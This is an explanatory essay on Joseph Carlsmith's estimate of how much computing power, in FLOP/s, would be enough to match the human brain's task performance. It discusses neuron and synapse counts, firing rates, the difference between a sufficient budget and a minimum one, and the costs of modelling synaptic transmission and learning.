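# How Much Computing Power Is Enough to Match a Human Brain's Task Performance

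## Tasks, brains and floating point operations

People who forecast the progress of artificial intelligence (AI) often compare computers with the human brain. One way to do this is to estimate how much computing power would be enough, with the right software, for a computer to perform every cognitive task that a typical human brain can. The estimate is usually given in floating point operations per second (FLOP/s), roughly the number of arithmetic steps a machine performs in a second. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith 2020) is the fullest treatment of the question. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, wrote it for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a grant-making organisation that wanted to know when AI systems might be able to do the things people do. He consulted more than 30 experts, most of them in neuroscience.

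Suppose a program that has already been written takes over from one person's brain. It receives everything the brain would have received through the senses, and it must respond as well as the person would, in the same time. A computer that is too slow might still reach the right answers, but as much as a year late. The question is what computer speed would be enough. That speed may be far higher than the minimum needed, and it is not a measurement of how many operations the brain performs.

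### What counts as a task

For Carlsmith, performing a task means producing the right outputs for a given set of inputs, where the specification of the task fixes which outputs are right and how long the performer has. Three examples show the level:

- reading a description of a complex software problem and writing code that solves it, within an hour
- reviewing a randomly chosen paper submitted to the journal *Nature* about as well as an average peer reviewer would, within a week
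- answering a new set of problems from the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for undergraduates, well enough for a perfect score, within six hours.

Whether a program has performed a task depends only on the inputs, the outputs and the time taken. A program may get from the software problem to the code in a way that no programmer's brain ever has, and it will still have performed the task. This is why the performance of current AI systems on such tasks is evidence about how little computing might be enough. Writing an exact specification of a task like peer review would be a lot of work. Carlsmith assumes that someone could do it, since little in the estimates depends on the details.

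The target is a single number F such that F FLOP/s is enough to perform any task the human brain can perform. F does not have to be enough for what Carlsmith calls a "superbrain", which would have the best human performance in every field ready at once.

This definition leaves out several things that people care about in brains. A program that wrote the peer review would have done the task even if it were not conscious. The definition also doesn't require the program to have moral status, or require a program that copied a particular person's abilities to be that person. Carlsmith takes no position on whether a system that matched the brain's task performance would have any of these properties. The estimate also covers only the brain's share of the work, although threading a needle takes fingers and some tasks may rely on information processing elsewhere in the body.

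### FLOP and FLOP/s

A floating point number is a computer's version of scientific notation. It consists of some digits multiplied by a base raised to a power, as when 6,020,000 is written as 6.02 × 10⁶, though computers nearly always use powers of two instead of ten. A FLOP is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two such numbers, and FLOP/s is the number of FLOPs performed per second. Carlsmith and others write large figures in the form 1e14, which means a 1 followed by 14 zeros, or a hundred trillion. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so 1e14 and 1e17 are three orders of magnitude apart.

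FLOP is an amount of work and FLOP/s is a rate, and the two are easy to mix up. Carlsmith mentions ResNet-152, a program that sorts pictures into categories and uses about 1e10 FLOP on each picture. To handle ten pictures a second, it needs 1e11 FLOP/s. Training it on example pictures took about 1e19 FLOP. A machine running at 1e14 FLOP/s would finish that training in about 28 hours, and a machine a hundred times slower would need nearly four months.

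By the same arithmetic, a task needs a time limit before we can calculate the speed it requires. If a program needed 3.6e18 FLOP (an invented figure) to solve the software problem, it would have to run at 1e15 FLOP/s to finish within the one-hour limit, but at only about 4e13 FLOP/s to finish within a day.

For a sense of scale, Carlsmith gives two machines of 2020. The V100, a graphics processor from the chipmaker Nvidia, cost about $10,000 and could perform up to about 1e14 FLOP/s. The Japanese supercomputer Fugaku cost about $1 billion and performed about 4e17 FLOP/s.

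Such figures also depend on numerical precision, meaning how many binary digits (bits) the machine uses for each number. Scientific computing traditionally uses 64 bits. AI programs can often use 16 or fewer, and a chip can do more operations per second when the numbers are shorter. The V100 is designed to do up to 16 times as many 16-bit operations as 64-bit operations per clock cycle. A FLOP/s figure with no stated precision can therefore be off by an order of magnitude, apart from any uncertainty about the brain.

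FLOP/s here measures the speed of the computer that would replace the brain, so the brain itself need not do floating point arithmetic. Carlsmith assumes only that some number of FLOP/s would be enough to perform the brain's tasks, however the brain performs them.

### Neurons, synapses and spikes

Many of the estimates start from the brain's parts, the most important of which is the neuron, a cell specialised for sending and receiving signals. A typical neuron has a main body, branches called dendrites that mostly receive signals, and a long fibre called the axon that carries signals away. The end of the axon splits into many branches, and each branch ends at a synapse, a junction with another cell, usually at one of that cell's dendrites.

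Neurons signal each other roughly as follows. Pumps in a neuron's outer membrane keep the concentrations of charged particles different on the two sides, which produces a voltage across the membrane. Incoming signals raise or lower this voltage. If it reaches a threshold, channels in the membrane open, charged particles rush in, and the voltage jumps briefly. This jump, called a spike or "action potential", travels down the axon to the synapses. There it can trigger the release of chemicals called neurotransmitters, which drift across a narrow gap and attach to receptors on the next neuron. The receptors cause channels in that neuron to open, which shifts its voltage. Carlsmith calls the arrival of one spike at one synapse a "spike through synapse", and many estimates of the brain's computing power are essentially counts of these events.

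Depending on the synapse, a spike can make the receiving neuron more or less likely to fire, and the effect can be strong or weak. Modellers often represent the expected size and direction of this effect with a single number, the synaptic weight. Weights change with the recent activity of the two neurons, among other things. These changes, called synaptic plasticity, are a large part of how the brain learns, though neurons also change in other ways, and synapses form and disappear.

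This standard picture leaves things out. Neurons also release chemicals that spread widely and affect whole groups of cells, and some pairs of neurons exchange electrical signals directly. The brain's non-neuronal cells, about as numerous as its neurons, may do more than maintenance. Researchers disagree about how much any of this adds to the computing power required.

The usual figure for the number of neurons in the human brain is 86 billion. It comes from a 2009 study by Frederico Azevedo and colleagues, who dissolved brain tissue into a uniform suspension of cell nuclei and counted the nuclei in samples of it. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, found that the figure is based on only four brains, all male. Their mean was 86.1 billion neurons with a standard deviation of 8.1 billion, which gives a 95% confidence interval for the average of about 73 to 99 billion. The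 only other whole-brain count that Goriely could find used the same technique on five elderly women and averaged 67 billion, with an interval of about 61 to 73 billion. Nobody has explained the difference, which could come from age, sex, brain weight or undetected errors in the method. Goriely concludes that the number of neurons in the human brain is not known.

That is a fair complaint about such a widely cited number, but it makes little difference here. The two averages differ by a factor of about 1.3, and the outer ends of the two intervals, 61 and 99 billion, differ by a factor of only 1.6. All four numbers round to 1e11 to the nearest power of ten.

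The number of synapses is harder to estimate. Most of the estimates Carlsmith found in research for Open Philanthropy put the average at 1,000 to 10,000 synapses per neuron, or 1e14 to 1e15 in the whole brain. The 2022 review *Multiscale Mechanobiology in Brain Physiology and Diseases* gives about 7,000 for each neuron in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, and a total of 1.5e14. The number of synapses is therefore uncertain by an order of magnitude, which adds the same uncertainty to any estimate that multiplies by it.

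### What the question takes for granted

The biggest assumption is that the right software exists. Software here includes trained models, whose behaviour comes from training rather than a programmer's instructions. Carlsmith warns that such software may be very hard to create, and a FLOP/s figure doesn't indicate how hard. Someone in 1950 with a modern laptop but no programs for it would have had plenty of FLOP/s but could have done very little with them.

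Carlsmith also assumes that sufficiently powerful computers could perform these tasks, and considers only non-quantum computers. Most scientists would accept that assumption, but a few writers reject it, including the physicist Roger Penrose, who has also suggested that quantum processes play a part in how the brain works. Carlsmith notes the disagreement but does not try to settle it.

Besides doing arithmetic, a computer has to store numbers (memory) and move them fast enough (bandwidth) to keep its processors from sitting idle. Carlsmith assumes enough memory and bandwidth to keep the processors fully busy, with no significant overheads, but not an unrealistic amount of either.

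The last condition rules out replacing computation with a giant lookup table. With unlimited memory, a computer could store every possible input with its correct output and perform any task with almost no arithmetic. Even if inputs were limited to strings of 100 characters, made up of the 26 letters and a space, the table would need about 1e143 entries, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Designers can also make less extreme trades between memory and arithmetic. The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich used extra arithmetic to save memory when running a large brain simulation. Storing all the synaptic weights would have taken 10,000 terabytes, more than he had, so the program recomputed the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step.

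Memory bandwidth can limit performance even more. Suppose a chip performs 1e14 FLOP/s and can read a trillion bytes per second from its memory. If each synaptic weight takes up two bytes, the chip can fetch 5e11 weights per second. If it uses each weight for only one multiplication and one addition, it performs 1e12 FLOP/s and leaves 99% of its arithmetic capacity unused. AI engineers avoid this by reusing each weight many times while it is on the chip, for instance by processing many inputs together, but a program that stands in for a single brain has only one stream of input. A reader commenting on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, made much the same argument about Nvidia's 4090 graphics card, which nominally reaches 1e14 FLOP/s or more. The commenter's rough guess was that, because of this bottleneck, a brain model would need about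 100 of them.

In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Adam Marblestone*, notes of a conversation with one of the organisation's technical advisors, Marblestone points out that the brain keeps long-term memory and computing in the same place. A conventional computer keeps them apart, and might need many additional operations just to find and update the right variables. Marblestone also thinks that much of the brain's hardware might serve to store and look up memories. If so, an estimate that excludes memory leaves out a good part of what the brain does.

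So a FLOP/s figure alone does not determine which machine to buy. If 1e14 FLOP/s were enough for the brain's tasks, one V100 with perfect software might still be unable to perform them, because the chip would also need sufficient memory and bandwidth, and a layout that suited the program.

### Whose brain

Because human brains differ, Carlsmith uses a "generic" human brain, a typical adult brain that represents all of them. A "task-functional model" is any computational model that replicates this brain's task performance.

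Brains differ considerably in size and neuron number, even within a species. Carlsmith cites a within-species variation of 10 to 50% in neuron number. In *Normative brain size variation and brain shape diversity in humans* (2018), Reardon, Seidlitz and colleagues report almost twofold variation in brain size among typically developing people. Neuron counts for the cortex alone vary more. *The uniqueness of the human brain*, a 2024 review, describes three studies in which individuals differed by 100% or more. A larger brain does not always have more neurons. Among the five women's brains in Goriely's analysis, the second lightest had the most neurons.

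Even if the computing requirement rose in strict proportion to brain size, the largest normal brain would need only about twice as many FLOP/s as the smallest. That is a difference of 0.3 orders of magnitude, while the uncertainty about synapses alone is a full order of magnitude. Size is also a poor guide to what a brain can do. Neuroscience News' *Bigger Brains Are Smarter, But Not By Much* reports a study in which factors other than brain size accounted for 98% of the variation in cognitive test performance.

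Differences in ability seem to pose a more serious problem. Hardly anyone could write a perfect Putnam paper, in six hours or in six weeks, so it is unclear in what sense a typical brain can perform that task. Carlsmith assumes that human brains are roughly similar at this level of precision, so enough computing power to replicate a generic brain is roughly enough for any task that some human brain can perform. On this view, a top scorer's advantage lies mostly in how their neurons are connected and what they have learned, which in a computer would be software. If instead a top scorer's brain computes two or three times as much per second as other people's, the estimate rises by the same factor.

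## Why a sufficient budget is not a minimum

For each task T that a generic brain can perform, m(T) is the smallest number of FLOP/s with which some possible program could perform T in the time allowed, even if nobody ever writes that program. A budget of F FLOP/s is sufficient if F is at least m(T) for every task the brain can perform. The minimum budget is the smallest sufficient one, which equals the largest m(T).

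Suppose the brain could do only three tasks, with these invented minimum requirements: 2e12 FLOP/s to solve the software problem, 5e11 to review the paper, and 3e13 to steer a bicycle through traffic. The minimum budget is then 3e13 FLOP/s, because cycling is the most demanding task. Any larger budget, such as 1e14 or 1e30 FLOP/s, is also sufficient.

Suppose someone builds a model of this brain that does all three tasks at 1e15 FLOP/s. That would prove the minimum is no higher than 1e15 FLOP/s. The true minimum is about 33 times lower, but nobody could learn that from the model's performance.

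The difference between a sufficient budget and a minimum matters to forecasters. Carlsmith points out that if a task is impossible below some number of FLOP/s, no AI system will perform it until computers reach that number. A sufficient budget doesn't set this limit, so AI systems might match the brain with much less computing power. They might also fail to match it for decades after the hardware is good enough, because nobody has developed the necessary software.

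### The old bridge

Carlsmith explains the distinction with an analogy. Suppose you want to build a bridge across the local river and wonder whether you have enough bricks. You count the bricks in the only such bridge that exists and find 100,000. That many must be enough, since you could copy the bridge, but you still don't know whether 60,000 would do. Perhaps the builders made the piers thicker than necessary or didn't know about a better kind of arch. To find the smallest possible number, you would need a theory of bridges as well as an example.

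As far as anyone knows, the brain does not run on floating point operations, so basing a computing budget on it requires estimating how many of these operations would do the same work as a given amount of brain activity. That estimate could be wrong in either direction. If it is too high, the budget is still sufficient but further above the minimum. If it is too low, the budget may be too small to match the brain's performance.

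A sufficient budget can far exceed the minimum. Carlsmith imagines someone who doesn't understand how a V100 works and tries to estimate its computing power from its parts. The chip has about 2e10 transistors, and its clock ticks about 1e9 times per second. Allowing one FLOP per transistor per tick gives 2e19 FLOP/s, which is 200,000 times what the chip can perform. Simulations of old chips have a similar overhead. When programmers simulated the 6502, a simple processor, transistor by transistor, the simulation ran about 1,000 times slower than the original chip, even on a computer with a clock about 1,000 times faster.

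An estimate can also be too low. If it left out a neural process that the brain's abilities depend on, it would give the budget for a model that doesn't work. So a figure derived from the brain is sufficient only if the conversion is right, and even then it is not the minimum.

### Proving that a budget is enough, or that it is needed

F is enough if every task has at least one program that runs within it. Showing that nothing less than F is enough requires only one task, but you must rule out every program that could perform it with less computing power. Computer scientists define upper and lower bounds in the same way. According to *O-notation in algorithm analysis* (2013), an upper bound on the resources a problem requires holds if some algorithm stays within it, while a lower bound must hold for all algorithms. Upper bounds are often easy to find, because a brute-force method that tries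 everything will supply one.

For a few problems the lower bound is easy to prove too. Ten names can stand in 3,628,800 orders. Comparing two names tells you which comes first, and in the worst case this rules out no more than half of the orders still possible. After 21 comparisons more than one order can remain, so any program that sorts ten names by comparing pairs will sometimes need at least 22. This holds even for programs nobody has thought of, as long as they sort by comparing pairs. It doesn't hold for a program that sorts the names into piles by first letter.

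For most problems, the minimum amount of computation is much harder to establish. *Conditional Complexity Hardness* (2024) describes what is known about circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. Claude Shannon showed in 1949 that almost all yes-or-no functions of a string of bits need circuits whose size grows exponentially with the length of the string. But as of 2024, nobody had proved that any function in NP, a large class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, needs circuits that grow faster than in proportion to the input. Unlike these functions, a good peer review has no exact definition, so a proof that reviewing takes at least 1e13 FLOP/s is a very distant prospect.

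So a model that fails at F does not show that F is too small. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Yet according to Carlsmith, in 2020 there was still no simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of situations. Modellers were held back more by not knowing what to simulate than by a lack of computing power. Even at a million FLOP/s per neuron, which Carlsmith treats as a generous allowance, the worm's neurons would need about 3e8 FLOP/s, and a V100 GPU can do over 300,000 times that.

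Failures can provide some evidence of a minimum. If many teams tried very different designs, and every design failed below some budget and worked above it, we should suspect that the budget was needed. But this would be evidence only about the designs people thought of.

Since proof is out of reach, estimates depend a lot on where people place the burden of proof. Carlsmith found that some experts start from simple models of neurons that have had some success and ask for a reason to add anything, while others start from the full biological complexity of the cell and ask for a reason to leave anything out. The first group will tend to arrive at lower estimates than the second, even if they agree about every experiment.

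### One program or many

The definition of m(T) allows each task to use the program that suits it best. Carlsmith often refers instead to a task-functional model, a single program that does everything a generic brain does. If such a model runs on F FLOP/s, F is sufficient. But even the most efficient single program might need more than the minimum budget defined above.

A program that can do every task may need more FLOP/s than the most demanding task does, and how much more depends on how the program works. One option is to store a separate program for each task, recognise which task has come up, and run the right program. This takes a lot of memory, but hardly more FLOP/s than the most demanding task, provided that recognising the task takes little computation. (Doing two things at once, such as walking while talking, counts as a task of its own.) Many neural networks instead use all their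 weights on every input. If a network like that could both review papers and ride a bicycle, it would do arithmetic on the weights it needs only for cycling while it was reviewing. A model that keeps every neuron in the brain up to date would also do arithmetic that the current task doesn't need.

A more demanding target is a "superbrain" that performs every task at peak human level. Suppose Einstein's physics takes x FLOP/s and a great novelist's writing takes y. A sufficient budget has to cover only the larger of x and y, unless the machine must do both at once, in which case it needs x + y. The machine also doesn't have to run a single model that holds both people's training and uses all of it at every step.

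### Why memory has to stay fixed

These definitions need a limit on memory, because a giant look-up table can replace nearly all arithmetic with memory. Without a limit, m(T) would fall to nearly zero for every task with a limited number of possible inputs, and so would the minimum budget. A budget of 1e15 FLOP/s would still be enough, but so would almost any other. Carlsmith rules this out by requiring a realistic amount of memory.

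Smaller tables are realistic. Chess programs can look up the best move in endgames with up to seven pieces instead of calculating it. Filling the table took computation, but that happened before the game, so it doesn't count towards the speed needed during play. m(T) excludes training compute for the same reason.

Strictly speaking, m(T), the minimum FLOP/s for a task, depends on how much memory is allowed, and "realistic" doesn't specify an exact amount. Carlsmith concedes that such trade-offs might complicate the idea of FLOP/s sufficient for a task. They are a bigger problem for the idea of a minimum. Anyone with a working design can state how much memory it uses, and others can judge whether that is reasonable. The minimum isn't tied to a particular design, so it changes with the amount of memory we decide to allow.

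### Is the brain close to the minimum?

Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI and a technical advisor to Open Philanthropy, suspected that the distinction would matter less than it seems. Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Paul Christiano*, notes of his conversations with Carlsmith in 2019 and 2020, gives his argument. The brain can perform a huge variety of tasks on a huge variety of inputs. For at least one of those tasks, on some inputs, the brain's method probably uses a substantial part of its resources and is "within an order of magnitude or two" of the most efficient method possible. One such task is enough, because the minimum budget must cover the most demanding task.

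Suppose that doing the brain's work by the brain's own methods would take C FLOP/s. If one task uses half of C, and the best possible program would be ten times as efficient as the brain's methods, then m(T) for that task is C/20. If the program would be a hundred times as efficient, m(T) is C/200. With C at 1e15, the minimum budget would be at least 5e13 FLOP/s in the first case and 5e12 in the second. So even if Christiano is right, the minimum could be about 200 times lower than a budget based on the brain.

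Christiano supports the suggestion with examples from computing. Many algorithms that computers ran in the 1960s, such as those for sorting, were probably already close to optimal. Another example is deciding whether any combination of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. The obvious method tries every combination, which for 30 variables means about a billion. Cleverer programs are far faster on many formulas, but computer scientists broadly agree, without proof, that no program is much faster on the hardest ones. A method that looks very wasteful can therefore be nearly the best available for some inputs. Christiano thinks that most algorithms have some family of inputs that suits them, and that the brain has so many possible tasks that a few of them are likely to suit it in this way.

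The part about resources seems reasonable. Carlsmith also expects that we could construct tasks that need most of the brain, and he would be surprised if evolution had kept large, resource-intensive parts that did nothing. But no single task has to use the whole brain. The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, holds about 80% of its neurons, yet some people born without one reportedly had mild or no intellectual impairment. Peer review may hardly use the cerebellum, even if calligraphy depends on it. If the most demanding task used only a fifth of the brain's resources, the gap would be five times as wide.

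The part about efficiency is more doubtful. A person needs several seconds to multiply 47 by 86 in their head, and a computer does it in one FLOP. People also sort lists and check logical formulas slowly and consciously, so the examples from computing don't carry over directly. Near-optimal methods are more likely in tasks that evolution has been refining for hundreds of millions of years, like vision or the control of movement. Even there, evolution was limited to slow, unreliable cells and a small energy budget, and could never start again from scratch. The brain seems to use large groups of neurons to represent a single quantity, perhaps because one noisy neuron can't do it reliably, and a digital computer doesn't need that redundancy.

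Another problem with C is that Christiano's claim is about the efficiency of the brain's algorithms, whereas many estimates count the computation needed to model its parts. Even if a V100 ran an optimal algorithm, a budget based on its transistors would be 200,000 times too high. If estimates based on neurons and synapses contain a similar error, they would exceed the minimum even if the brain's algorithms were efficient.

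Finally, the task that sets the minimum may not be one that anyone wants to automate. If that task is catching a ball in a gusty wind, writing software or reviewing papers could still need far less computing power. Neither Christiano nor Carlsmith identifies a task that meets both conditions, and Carlsmith says he did not investigate the claim. The claim is a reason to doubt that the gap is astronomically large, but I would not use it to treat a sufficient budget as a minimum.

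### Carlsmith's two probabilities

Carlsmith thinks that 1e15 FLOP/s would more likely than not be enough to match the brain's task performance, given the right software. This means he puts the chance that the minimum budget is 1e15 FLOP/s or less above 50%. He puts the chance that the minimum is greater than 1e21 FLOP/s below 10%.

The second statement means more than 90% confidence that 1e21 is enough, although it is worded as a claim about what is required. Both statements are therefore about sufficiency, and neither sets a lower limit on M. Someone who was sure that M was only 1e11 could agree with both. Carlsmith notes that the minimum could be lower than all of his estimates, since the brain is only one example of a system that performs these tasks.

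Other authors have read the figures differently. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) presents 1e15 to 1e21 as a range for the amount of computation occurring in the brain. But Carlsmith thinks M is probably at or below 1e15, so 1e15 is not the bottom of a range. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, takes 1e15 as the brain's computation and raises it by one to two orders of magnitude on the grounds that the brain is highly efficient. This gives a "minimum runtime compute cost" of 1e24 FLOP per year, or about 3e16 FLOP/s, for the tasks that are hardest to automate. That may be a sensible guess at what real software will need, but it can't be the minimum if 1e15 is enough, although the model allows for two orders of magnitude of error either way.

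Part of the confusion may come from Carlsmith's use of 1e15 FLOP/s for a second, narrower quantity. It is also his rough median for the computing power needed to run a model with a unit for every neuron and a connection for every synapse, each playing roughly the same role as its counterpart in the brain. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) uses the number in about this sense, as the computing power needed to match the brain's competence in a brain-like way.

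Carlsmith's more detailed probabilities for this narrower quantity add up to about a 15% chance that a neuron-by-neuron model could run on 1e13 FLOP/s, 45% on 1e15, 75% on 1e17 and 95% on 1e21. Any budget that can run such a model is sufficient, so to be consistent, Carlsmith must be at least this confident that each budget is enough when any method is allowed. For example, he should be at least 75% confident that 1e17 is enough. At 1e15, his confidence rises from about 45% for the neuron-by-neuron model to over 50% when any program will do.

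He doesn't say how far over 50%. That would depend on how many FLOP/s superintelligent aliens would use for the same tasks, which he did not try to work out. The probabilities are his own judgements, and he warns that the experts he interviewed may have been more sympathetic to low requirements than the field as a whole.

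## Estimates from counting neurons, synapses and spikes

Published estimates of the computing power needed to replicate what the brain does range from 1e12 to 1e28 FLOP/s, according to *Brain performance in FLOPS*, a survey by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. The most common approach is to multiply the number of synapses by the rate at which spikes arrive at each one and by the number of operations used to represent each arrival. Carlsmith cites nine such estimates from between 1989 and 2017, which range from about 1e12 to 1e17 operations per second. They differ mainly because they use different synapse counts and firing rates. All nine are based on counting spikes through synapses, so none is a good guide if that is the wrong thing to count.

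Carlsmith's own version, the "mechanistic method," is broader. He estimates the FLOP/s needed to model the brain's parts in enough detail to replicate its task performance. This includes modeling the effects of spikes at synapses, whether each neuron fires, learning, and any other signals between cells.

### What a model can leave out

The estimates depend heavily on how much biological detail is needed. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated in their 2008 study *Whole Brain Emulation* that simulating the random behaviour of single molecules throughout the brain would take 1e43 FLOP/s. Carlsmith avoids nearly all of this computation with the premise that what happens inside a cell can matter to the brain's tasks only if it changes the signals the cell sends to other cells.

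A model can take a cell's place if it receives the same signals as the real cell and sends the same signals in response. Models like this for every cell involved in the brain's tasks would together make a task-functional model. For example, suppose a gene switches on in a neuron, and the neuron then strengthens a synapse by building extra receptors there. The model has to get the new strength right, and roughly when it changes, but it can leave out the gene. Carlsmith first heard this idea from Dario Amodei, then a technical advisor to Open Philanthropy.

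I find the premise hard to dispute, but it doesn't by itself limit how much computation is needed, because working out the right signals could take a lot. Several experts told Carlsmith that neurons must be doing something fairly simple, since so little information goes in and comes out. A neuron might receive 10,000 to 100,000 bits per second and send about 10. But a calculation with a small input and output can still be huge. Finding the two prime factors of RSA-240, a number of only about 800 bits, took the equivalent of about 900 years on one processor core. Neurons presumably don't factorise large numbers, and Carlsmith suspects that the experts' argument is a good one, but he couldn't find a version of it that produced a number.

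### Spikes through synapses

The central calculation is:

FLOP/s = synapses × spikes per second at each synapse × FLOP per spike through synapse

Carlsmith's lowest values give 1e14 × 0.1 × 1 = 1e13 FLOP/s, and his highest give 1e15 × 1 × 100 = 1e17 FLOP/s. The tenfold range in the synapse count, which comes from the first section, accounts for one of the four orders of magnitude between these results.

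The estimates also differ because they assume different firing rates. Some neurons can fire more than 100 times per second, and several older estimates used 100 as the average. Recordings from living animals suggest that neurons usually fire between 0.01 and 10 times per second. Even these rates may be too high, because electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells. By one estimate, more than 90% of the neurons in the cat's primary visual cortex may be nearly silent.

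Carlsmith gives most weight to evidence about energy. Every spike uses energy because the cell's pumps must afterwards push charged particles back across the membrane. In *The Cost of Cortical Computation* (2003), Peter Lennie calculated that the cortex has enough energy for an average of 0.16 spikes per second per neuron. When he chose values that all tended to underestimate the energy a spike uses, the average rose only to 0.94. An average of 1.8 would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes, and 13 would use more than the whole body.

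This argument is persuasive because it doesn't depend on which cells an electrode happens to find. But it relies on Lennie's figure for the energy a spike uses, and it covers only the cortex. The experts Carlsmith spoke to tended to use average rates of 1 to 10 spikes per second. If the true average were 10, Lennie's estimate would be off by one or two orders of magnitude, and the top of Carlsmith's range would rise to 1e18 FLOP/s. AI Impacts estimates that 1.8e13 to 6.4e14 spikes pass through synapses per second in the whole brain, which is within Carlsmith's range of 1e13 to 1e15.

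The last input is the amount of arithmetic per spike. In the simplest model, the program adds the synaptic weight to the receiving neuron's voltage each time a spike arrives, which takes one FLOP. It doesn't need to multiply, because a spike either arrives or doesn't. A neuron with 5,000 synapses, each receiving a spike every two seconds, would need 2,500 additions per second, and 1e11 such neurons would need 2.5e14.

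In an artificial neural network, each unit passes on a number that resembles a firing rate. The program multiplies this number by a weight and adds up the results, which takes two FLOP per connection. Because a firing rate summarises several spikes, this also comes to less than two FLOP per spike.

These operations don't need to be very precise. Thomas Bartol and colleagues estimated in 2015 that a synapse stores at least 4.7 bits, enough to distinguish about 26 strengths. Other estimates range from a quarter of a bit to five bits. The neuroscientist Christof Koch suggested six or seven bits for the neuron's voltage, since noise would mask finer differences. Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit arithmetic would be enough. An ordinary FLOP uses 32 bits, so his estimate allows for more precision than he thinks is needed.

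Real synapses are more complicated than a single addition, partly because they are unreliable. When a spike arrives, the chance that a given release site releases any neurotransmitter can be below 10% or above 90%. A program could imitate this by drawing a random number, which Paul Christiano expects to take little compute, and many network models leave the randomness out. The neuroscientist Erik De Schutter told Carlsmith that whether the brain controls this randomness in more complicated ways is still an open question.

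The effect of a spike also takes time to build up and fade as channels open and close. Rahul Sarpeshkar, an engineer who designs brain-inspired circuits, allows 40 FLOP for a response lasting 20 milliseconds, or two FLOP per millisecond. Carlsmith's upper figure of 100 FLOP covers this and leaves room for anything he has missed. It is an allowance, and nobody has measured how much arithmetic a spike through a synapse needs.

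### Deciding when to fire

Neurons' own calculations may matter even though there are 1,000 to 10,000 times fewer neurons than synapses. A program may have to check each neuron many times per second to see whether it should fire, even if it rarely does. If each neuron is checked a thousand times per second and fires once per second, the frequent checks make up for the smaller number of neurons.

Carlsmith compares several models of a neuron. The one that needs the least computation is a threshold unit of the kind common in artificial neural networks. It passes on its total input if that is positive and otherwise outputs zero. The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich's model has two equations, one of which describes the voltage. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, from the 1950s, also describes how the channels in the membrane open and close. Carlsmith takes the computing requirements of the last two from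 a comparison that Izhikevich published in 2004.

| Model of the neuron | FLOP per step | Length of step | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for 1e11 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold unit | 1 | 10 ms | 100 | 1e13 |
| Izhikevich | 13 | 1 ms | 13,000 | about 1e15 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley | 120 | 0.1 ms | 1.2 million | about 1e17 |

Carlsmith treats the Izhikevich model as a reasonable default. It can reproduce many firing patterns that simpler models can't, such as firing that starts fast and then slows under steady input. Izhikevich has argued that whole families of more detailed models differ from his only by a change of coordinates. If that is right, the Hodgkin-Huxley model's extra arithmetic adds very little. Carlsmith's best guess is that running the Izhikevich model for every neuron takes more computation than the brain's tasks require, so he uses 1e17 FLOP/s as his upper figure. That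 guess depends partly on experiments that test how well simple models predict real neurons' behavior.

These estimates also depend on how often the program has to check each neuron. Christiano suggested that it could collect a neuron's inputs over many steps and then calculate all the spikes for that period at once. Sarpeshkar counts 1,200 FLOP only when a neuron fires, enough to run the Hodgkin-Huxley model for a millisecond. At one spike per second, this would reduce the last figure in the table from 1.2e17 to 1.2e14 FLOP/s. But some networks of simple spiking neurons synchronise correctly only with time steps as short as a thousandth of a millisecond.

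### The cost of learning

The estimates so far assume that synaptic weights stay fixed. Someone who already knows how to tie their shoes may be able to do it without changing any weights. But the brain can also learn a new task over weeks, so an estimate of sufficient computing power has to include that learning.

Many of the brain's changes are rare compared with spikes. In adult mice, about 3 to 5% of dendritic spines (small bumps on the dendrites where many synapses sit) disappeared over two weeks, and a similar share formed. If human synapses form and disappear at that rate, these changes are over a million times rarer than spikes through synapses, and a program could use thousands of FLOP on each one without adding much to the total. Other changes are faster. A synapse can become stronger or weaker for a few hundred milliseconds after activity, and one form of learning depends on the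 order of spikes only a few milliseconds apart. Even when a change is rare, a program might have to track the conditions for it constantly.

Nobody knows what rule the brain uses to change its synapses, so Carlsmith looks at how much computation known rules would need. In a Hebbian rule, the change in a synapse depends on the recent activity of the two neurons it connects, sometimes together with a signal such as reward. Each update takes perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP. With one update for every spike through a synapse, the total would be 3e13 to 5e15 FLOP/s.

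Most artificial neural networks learn by gradient descent, which adjusts each weight in the direction that reduces the error. The program finds these directions by working backwards through the network, which takes about as much computation as running it forwards, so learning this way roughly doubles the computing power needed. Researchers disagree about whether the brain does anything similar, but three of Carlsmith's interviewees, Konrad Kording, Barak Pearlmutter and Blake Richards, favoured estimates on this scale.

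More elaborate versions of gradient descent also account for how the slope changes, which would take far more computation. For a network with 1e14 weights, a full table of how every pair of weights interacts would have 1e28 entries. Christiano thinks it extremely implausible that the brain does this, and Carlsmith found nobody who had proposed a way it could.

If a synapse's weight changes easily, new learning soon overwrites old memories, but if it changes only with difficulty, the brain learns too slowly. To address this, Marcus Benna and Stefano Fusi proposed a model synapse in 2016 that replaces the single weight with several linked variables, some fast and some slow. Carlsmith estimates, with great uncertainty, that this would multiply the computation needed for a simple model by 2 to 30. In 2018, Christos Kaplanis and colleagues tried such synapses in artificial learning systems and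 found that the systems forgot less. They added 30 variables per synapse, but the program took only 1.5 to 2 times as long to run.

Energy use gives another rough indication of how much computation learning adds, but I would put little weight on it, because a chemical process that uses hardly any energy in a cell can take a great deal of computation to simulate. On Lennie's figures, more than half of the energy used in the cortex goes to ordinary signalling between neurons, so less than half can go to learning. If computation used the same amount of energy everywhere in the brain, including learning would less than double the estimate of computing power.

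Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOP per spike through synapse for learning, the same upper figure as for transmission. Several experts were sympathetic to a range of 1 to 100. Kording also suggested that the brain might learn by adjusting ion channels, which far outnumber synapses in a neuron. In that case the multipliers above would apply to a much larger starting figure. Carlsmith considers learning one of the largest uncertainties in the method. His estimates for transmission, firing and learning add up to 3e13 to 3e17 FLOP/s, but he keeps to 1e13 to 1e17 because the inputs are too rough for a factor of three to matter.

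### Glia, neuromodulators and gap junctions

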